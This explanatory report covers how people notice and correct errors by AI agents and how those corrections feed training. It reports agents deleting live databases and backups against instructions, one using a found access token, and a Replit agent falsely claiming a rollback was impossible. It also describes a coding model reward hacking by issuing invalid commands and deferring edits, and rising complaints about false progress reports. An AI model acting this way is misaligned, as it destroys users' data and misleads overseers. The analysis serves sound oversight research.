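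Participants were more likely to report failures of kinds they considered easy to notice. Only 5 of 17 reported an agent bypassing a security control, and only 1 of 14 reported one exposing private information. These failures may be rare, or they may have happened without participants finding out. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because participants could report only the failures they had noticed.

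One participant described comparing the files to see everything an agent had changed, discarding it all and redoing the small fix they had requested by hand. This person now checks the changes before saving them to the project's history, instead of trusting the agent's summary. The account matches the coding logs, where developers took over most often after an agent did unrequested work.

Changes to the agent's instructions were the most common longer-term response, making up 36% of the changes participants proposed. Nobody changed the instructions in the AGDebugger study, where each participant had only one run to fix. Repeated use may therefore encourage deeper corrections, at least for failures that people notice.

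### What a rollback restores

Products differ in what they copy at a saved point, and so in what a rollback can restore. Replit's agent builds web applications, and according to The Stack, the company's documentation says that a rollback covers the application, any database changes and the conversation with the agent. A rollback also discards the user's own edits since the saved point, so it removes good work as well as errors.

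The table follows from how such copies work. A particular product may cover more or less.

| What the agent changed | Does a checkpoint restore it? | What else a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| A file the checkpoint tracks | Yes | |
| A file outside the tracked folders | No | Restore it from a separate backup |
| A database hosted with the application | With some products | Restore it from the host's backup |
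| A database at another company | No | Ask that company to restore it |
| A message the agent sent | No | Delete it if possible, and send a correction |
| A payment | No | Cancel it or ask for a refund |

Backups cover some of these gaps, but they expire. The cloud provider Railway can copy a customer's data daily, weekly or monthly. According to Railway's *Backups*, it keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days.

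These limits make a rollback much more useful for errors that people notice quickly. Suppose a company uses all three schedules and an agent deletes its booking database. Someone notices within the hour and restores the latest daily copy, which loses at most about a day of bookings. Now suppose the agent instead enters wrong prices, and nobody notices for ten days. Every daily copy contains the wrong prices. The latest clean weekly copy could be 17 days old, and restoring it could lose all the bookings made since. If nobody notices for three months, no clean copy is left.

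The two rollbacks take the same few clicks, but in one case the error went unnoticed for longer. A person who knows that a rollback would destroy two weeks of good work may decide to leave the wrong prices in place or correct them one by one.

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a more precise option for Postgres databases. It creates a separate copy of the database as it was at any chosen moment within a certain period. The company could then copy the old prices across and keep its recent bookings. But someone would have to work out when the error began, which takes more effort than choosing yesterday's backup. Railway also warns that a backup is unverified until someone has restored it.

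### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them.

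These instructions were meant to give Lemkin a veto, but they were only free text, which the agent could and did ignore. An approval prompt enforced by the software would have blocked the command until Lemkin answered.

The deletion was easy to notice because the data was gone and the agent called its action a "catastrophic failure" in its messages. Lemkin couldn't easily tell whether a rollback would help. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin said that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but then reported that the rollback had worked.

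Other accounts of the recovery differ. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but according to an article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit recovered it. Lemkin's posts are the most direct evidence that the rollback worked. They are also consistent with Replit's documentation, but that refers to the "development environment", so a user could reasonably have wondered whether the rollback covered live data.

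The agent's false statement could have kept the user from trying a rollback that worked. People usually ask whether a rollback is possible before they try one, and asking the agent that caused the problem is quicker than checking the documentation. Almost anyone would check the documentation after losing a whole database, but after a smaller loss a person might well believe the agent and rebuild the work by hand.

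Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, he announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a planning-only mode. The separation would help even if nobody were watching the agent, because the agent could no longer reach the live data while building the application.

### The PocketOS deletion

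The second case involved PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The company's founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored alongside it.

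Abdelwahab explains on the blog of Railway, the host, that the agent found an access token, which works like a password for programs, and used it to send a deletion command directly to Railway's systems. Railway carried out such commands immediately and offered no way to undo them, but when a person deleted the same data through the website, Railway kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their mind.

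Whether a rollback was available therefore depended on how the agent deleted the data. Someone who had used only the website could easily have believed that every deletion was reversible for two days. The user couldn't restore a backup, the usual alternative, because the same command had deleted the backups. Railway eventually recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reports that both companies began working on better safeguards, and Railway now keeps deleted data for 48 hours regardless of how someone deletes it.

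A pause would have been little use against a single command that finished within nine seconds. Even a longer deletion can remove many files before a person stops it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a user who took ten seconds to notice and press Escape would lose more than 4,000 files.

A single destructive action deleted each database, so these errors were visible and, in the sense used here, shallow, but they were also extremely serious. The chance to veto an action can therefore be very valuable if someone actually reads the request. Incidents like these can't show which errors are most common, because they became news for their sudden and obvious losses, while an agent that books slightly overpriced hotels for a year is unlikely to make headlines.

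### What people want from a repair

When a rollback can't restore everything, someone has to choose another way to limit the damage. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which repairs people prefer and whether agents can learn to choose them.

In one example, an agent posts a spreadsheet with sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of the private accounting channel. Rolling back the agent's own files wouldn't help. The agent has to delete the message, check who still has access, post the spreadsheet in the right channel and tell the people affected, but it can't make anyone forget what they have already read.

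Li and colleagues used a language model to write 775 scenarios of this kind, along with possible repair plans. Twenty people with programming skills first explained what they liked and disliked about some of the plans. The researchers drew up eight criteria from their answers. Four concerned the repair itself: how thorough, focused and fast it was, and how likely it was to work. The other four were whether it prevented a recurrence, avoided new harm, kept people informed and respected the user's choices.

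A larger group then compared and annotated 1,130 pairs of plans. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent the harm from recurring. Their priorities also varied with the situation. For instance, they gave more weight to communication and respect for the user's choices in scenarios about mental health support.

This looks like a preference for shallow repairs. The effort of making a correction can't explain it, because the raters only had to choose a plan for the agent to carry out. But speed can be the right priority when harm is still spreading. The problems were also invented, so the raters had nothing to lose if one came back. A company that had lost its database might care much more about prevention.

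People also disagreed a lot. For 130 of the pairs, two people gave independent ratings, and their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each plan in a pair were equally likely to be preferred, they would agree about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An agent that follows the average preference will therefore often choose a repair that a particular user wouldn't.

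Li and colleagues gave 50 repair tasks on a simulated computer to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test whether the preferences were still useful. In one version, the agent worked without extra guidance. In the other two, it drew up ten plans for each task, and a second model picked one. That model was either GPT-4.1 with the eight criteria or a much smaller model trained on the 1,130 comparisons. People then watched pairs of complete repairs and said which they preferred.

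From these ratings, Li and colleagues estimate that people would prefer the agent guided by the trained model to the unguided one 67% of the time, compared with 61% for the agent guided by the written criteria. The estimates also imply that the trained model would beat the written criteria about 56% of the time. The guidance helped more when the agent had 15 steps to repair the damage than when it had 50.

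The agent knew from the start of every task that something had gone wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure the effort of noticing the problem. The percentages also aren't success rates, since the better of two repairs can still leave much of the damage in place. If raters preferred a quick, focused repair to prevention, as they did when comparing plans, an agent could win these comparisons without removing the cause of the problem.

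## What happens when corrections become training data

A correction can fix a single run, and it can also affect future runs if a company logs it and uses it to train later models. If people mostly correct visible errors, the next model may improve mainly on those.

Companies often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes behaviour that earned a high score, or reward, more likely. For coding tasks, the reward can come from automatic tests. Rewards can also come from corrections, but developers first have to decide what each correction means.

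### What each channel reveals

| Channel | What the log shows | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The person refused one action | Why, and what they wanted instead |
| Plan edit | The plan before and after the change | Whether the person read the steps they left alone |
| Rollback | The person rejected everything after a certain point | Which of those steps was wrong |
| Free text | A reason, and often the desired result | How widely the reason applies |
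| Pause | The person stopped the agent | Whether anything was wrong |

If the administrator in the Lisbon example refuses the €210 room, training on that refusal could discourage the agent from booking that hotel, paying that price or booking hotels in general. A message stating the junior colleague's limit would make the correction much less ambiguous. The quickest corrections therefore tend to be the least informative for training.

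A rollback is more informative when the person then tries again. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool that lets a user branch off from an earlier point in a coding agent's trace. The tool compares the work before and after the branch and uses the difference to write a reusable instruction. In one case, the instruction was to ask about the visual design before building a web page.

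A pause is harder to interpret, although its timing might help. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) notes that earlier work on correcting robots mostly used the correction itself, not when or why the person stepped in. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training and tended to step in when progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so treating every correction as right would also train the robot on some of the people's mistakes.

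### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single way to interpret all these kinds of feedback. They treat feedback as a choice among the options a person had, and assume that people tend to choose options with good results. The person chooses option *k* with probability

*P*(*k*) = exp(*β* · *r*(*ψ*(*k*))) / Σ exp(*β* · *r*(*ψ*(*c*))).

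Here *ψ*(*k*) is the course of events that option *k* leads to, and *r* is how much the person values it. The sum covers every available option *c*. *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When *β* is zero they choose at random, and when it is high they almost always choose the best. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer from the choice what the person probably values.

A person watching a robot can switch it off or do nothing. Switching it off is evidence that they would rather the robot stand still than complete its planned movement. By the same reasoning, doing nothing is evidence that they approve of the plan.

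This reasoning goes wrong if it ignores effort. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent booked the wrong seat. The administrator would lose 60 seconds later if the seat were wrong, or if a "correction" replaced the right seat. Let *β* be 0.1 per second. If correcting takes no effort, the administrator would leave a wrong seat uncorrected only 0.25% of the time. If it takes a 58-second message, correcting saves only two seconds overall, and the administrator would leave a wrong seat uncorrected 45% of the time. The table shows what the agent should conclude when it receives no correction.

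| Assumption about the administrator | Chance that the seat is wrong, after silence |
|---|---|
| Correcting takes no effort | 0.1% |
| Correcting takes 58 seconds | 16% |
| The administrator never looked at the seat | 30% |

An agent that ignores the effort of correcting it would treat silence as near-certain approval. But if the administrator never looked, silence is equally likely whether the seat is right or wrong, so it is not evidence of either.

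*MILE* (2025) includes effort in a model of how people correct robots. In the model, a person steps in only if their own action would be considerably better than what they expect the robot to do, and the required margin depends on the effort of stepping in. The model covers the effort of acting on a problem the person expects, but a supervisor who doesn't know that the budget is wrong wouldn't expect one.

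The way a person chooses to correct an agent can also be evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that had to reach a goal without crossing lava, and a person who could either redirect it or switch it off. When every possible redirection led through lava, the person usually switched it off. A robot that considered the options the person had passed over became more certain that lava was bad. But when the simulated person chose between the two types of correction at random, the same reasoning led to worse conclusions. Someone who vetoes an action because vetoing takes only one key press could mislead an agent in a similar way. Jeon and colleagues note that their model could include the person's effort, but their experiments didn't.

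### Edits as a measure of effort

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) measures the user's effort by edit distance. The agent drafts a text and the user edits it. The edit distance is the smallest number of tokens (short pieces of text) that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. The agent tries to keep the total edit distance low over many drafts.

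After a user substantially edits a draft, a language model describes the preference that would explain the edit, such as a liking for bullet points. The agent looks up the descriptions from similar earlier tasks before it writes the next draft. If the user changes little or nothing in that draft, the agent keeps the description it used.

This method had the lowest edit cost of those Gao and colleagues compared, over 200 rounds each of summarising documents and writing emails. But GPT-4 simulated the user, checking every draft against a fixed list of preferences and editing any that fell short. A real person in a hurry might send a flawed draft unchanged. The agent would then record an edit cost of zero and could reuse the mistaken description in similar tasks.

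Edit distance also measures only the effort of expressing a correction. Changing €240 to €120 in the Lisbon plan replaces a token or two, while turning the itinerary into bullet points might change dozens. An agent that minimises edit distance would therefore gain more from learning the administrator's preferred layout than the right budget, even though the budget matters more and took longer to check.

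### Training on what users do next

Recent methods can train models on ordinary conversations, without asking users for ratings. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives the model the user's next message and recalculates the probability of each token in the model's earlier answer. Training then makes a token more likely if its probability rose and less likely if it fell. If a user asks for only "yes" or "no" and complains when the model answers in a full sentence, the training discourages the extra words.

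They trained models on about 14,000 real chatbot conversations from a collection chosen for signs of feedback. The share of instruction-following tasks that one model, Qwen3-8B, completed correctly rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With conversations picked at random, it rose to 84.5%, while the model's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also reported mixed results. Using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

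About 6,000 other conversations in the collection had only one user message, so this method could not learn from them. When a user's next message was about something else, the training signal was usually close to zero and occasionally slightly positive. A user who believes a wrong answer and moves on to another question would therefore do little to discourage that answer, and might slightly reinforce it.

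But there is no sign that this made the model less accurate overall. Qwen3-8B's score on a knowledge test, which counts wrong answers whether or not a user would notice them, rose from 62.5 to 63.3 with the selected conversations and barely changed, to 62.4, with the random ones.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, using reinforcement learning in simulated versions of real coding sessions. Cursor rewards correct and concise code, as well as good coding style and communication, and penalizes habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. It separately tests how well the model handles interruptions and user feedback.

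*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, also describes training on real users. Cursor releases a version of the model, converts users' responses into rewards, and can release an updated version about five hours later. In a comparison on live users, this training made the agent's edits stay in the code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

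Both are measured improvements in how users responded, but an error that nobody notices also stays in the code and draws no complaint, so it would count as a success on both measures. Cursor runs its own tests on each new version before release, which may catch some of these errors.

The training also exposed gaps in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model tried to use a tool with an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because those failures didn't count against it. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and fixed both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than in simulated tests. That seems right for failures that users can see, but if a model learned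 to produce silent errors instead of visible ones, users might not respond any worse.

### Errors missing from the log

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors. Sixty are visible, and people correct 80% of those. Forty are silent, and people correct 20%.

| | Errors | Corrections in the log | Weight per correction | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 60 | 48 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 60 |
| Silent | 40 | 8 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 40 |
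| Silent share | 40% | 14% | | 40% |

Silent errors make up 40% of the agent's errors but only 14% of the corrections used for training. Weighting each correction by the inverse of the rate at which that type of error is corrected restores the original proportions.

Without the weights, the log can also make progress look greater than it is. If training halves the visible errors and doesn't change the silent ones, corrections fall by 43%, from 56 to 32, while the errors that people leave in place fall by only 14%, from 44 to 38. These figures are calculated from assumed rates. The training studies above didn't count silent errors separately, so they can't show whether this gap occurs in practice.

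The weights are accurate only if the estimated correction rates are. Eight silent corrections imply 40 silent errors if people correct 20% of such errors, 80 if they correct 10%, and 20 if they correct 40%. Across these rates, the estimated silent share would range from 25% to 57%. A large weight also magnifies mistakes. At a 20% correction rate, one mistaken complaint would count as five errors. Weighting also can't recover a kind of error that people never correct, because the log has no examples to weight.

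A company can't work out the rates from the log alone because, as with refused commands in Claude Code, the same number of corrections could come from a few errors that people usually catch or from many that they usually miss. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with users who copy an answer only if they like it and have a reason to copy it. Its method estimates the probabilities of these two conditions together, using the content of each prompt and answer. The method is provably unbiased if the probabilities it assigns to the possible reasons for not copying are correct, but a company would need some outside evidence to check that.

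*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated users who were more likely to rate bad answers than good ones, then tested how well different methods estimated the share of good answers. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models without good information about response rates were still off by 22 to 33 points, but one that used rough knowledge of those rates was off by only 4 to 13. A company can roughly estimate how often its users press the rating buttons, but it is harder to find out how often they miss a silent error, because the users themselves don't know.

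Researchers can estimate how often people correct an agent's errors by planting errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did in a programming experiment, or by having experts inspect a random sample of finished work. But the rates from one setting may not apply in another, and in the programming experiment they varied widely even between tasks.

Some tests of training methods avoid this difficulty by removing feedback at random. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) includes a test in which half the tasks receive no feedback. If people corrected a random half of the 100 errors above, the log would contain about 30 visible errors and 20 silent ones, so silent errors would still make up 40%. A method that works well with random gaps may therefore do worse when people overlook one kind of error more than another.

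### How recorded errors changed over time

If training is more likely to fix errors that are easy to detect, the mix of remaining errors should change over time. Tang and colleagues found such a change between February 2025 and April 2026 in 20,574 sessions from public code repositories. Developers made fewer objections per message to the agents' work over that period. The shares of objections about faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work fell, while the shares about violated instructions and false progress reports rose.

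Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and finished tasks, which are easy to measure, more than following a developer's instructions and reporting honestly. They inferred this without information about how companies trained the agents. Cursor has tried to correct this kind of imbalance by adding rewards for communication and other behaviour.

There are several other possible explanations.

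- A share can rise just because something else falls. Suppose 30 of 100 objections concern faulty code and 30 concern broken instructions. If the faulty code complaints halve and nothing else changes, the share about broken instructions rises from 30% to 35%.
- Terminal sessions became more common, and developers in terminals object more to broken instructions and less to faulty code. The share about broken instructions still rose significantly in both terminals and editors. The share about false reports also rose in both, but not significantly in either.
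- Developers often fix small coding faults in the editor without telling the agent. If they did so more often over time, recorded faults would fall even if the code were no better.
- The models themselves changed, and developers may have started giving them more instructions to break.

The trend is also poor evidence that training on users' corrections neglects silent errors. Developers readily object when an agent breaks their instructions, so training on their objections should have reduced that share. The pattern fits training on automatic tests better, because tests can detect faulty code but usually can't detect that an agent ignored a request to keep a change small.

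### Simulated users

Companies can also use logged corrections to build simulated users that respond to new agents. In *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), a language model reads a recorded coding session and lists what the user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what led them to raise or drop each request. When a new agent does the same task, the simulated user checks its work against this list and writes a reply in the original user's style. Resending the recorded messages wouldn't work, because the user might have been complaining about something the new agent hasn't done.

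Kim and colleagues tested the method on 89 sessions. Its replies scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real users' replies, compared with 51.3 for the best competing method. They then ran each task with one agent that repeated actions the real user had objected to and another that avoided them. The second agent won 66.3% of the comparisons, which were scored on both task success and the number of messages the simulated user had to send. In a separate study, 16 people saw simulations of themselves and marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them and 38% as partly like them.

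The simulated users probably have the same gap as the log. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they count a result as accepted if the real user didn't object to it, and that a simulated user doesn't react to anything for which the recording has no evidence. If an administrator never noticed that a hotel was over budget, the simulation would treat the hotel as acceptable. A new agent would then get no complaint for making the same mistake, and might get no credit for using the right limit.

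The simulated user is more thorough than a person in one respect, because it reads every tool call and result. If the original administrator had objected to the wrong budget even once, the simulation could catch the same mistake deep in another agent's trace. This removes much of the effort of noticing errors, but only those the original user knew to care about.

None of these tests measured the gap directly. Every session had to include at least one objection, and the comparison between agents used only actions that users had objected to. The 16 participants could judge whether a reply sounded like them, but they would have struggled to spot a missing complaint about an error they had never noticed. A direct test would have experts search recorded sessions for errors that users had not objected to, then check whether the simulated users object when a new agent repeats them.

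Kim and colleagues use their simulated users to compare agents, not to train them. If a company trained agents with simulated users, it could produce far more feedback than real users provide, but the additional feedback would still be based on what the original users had noticed.
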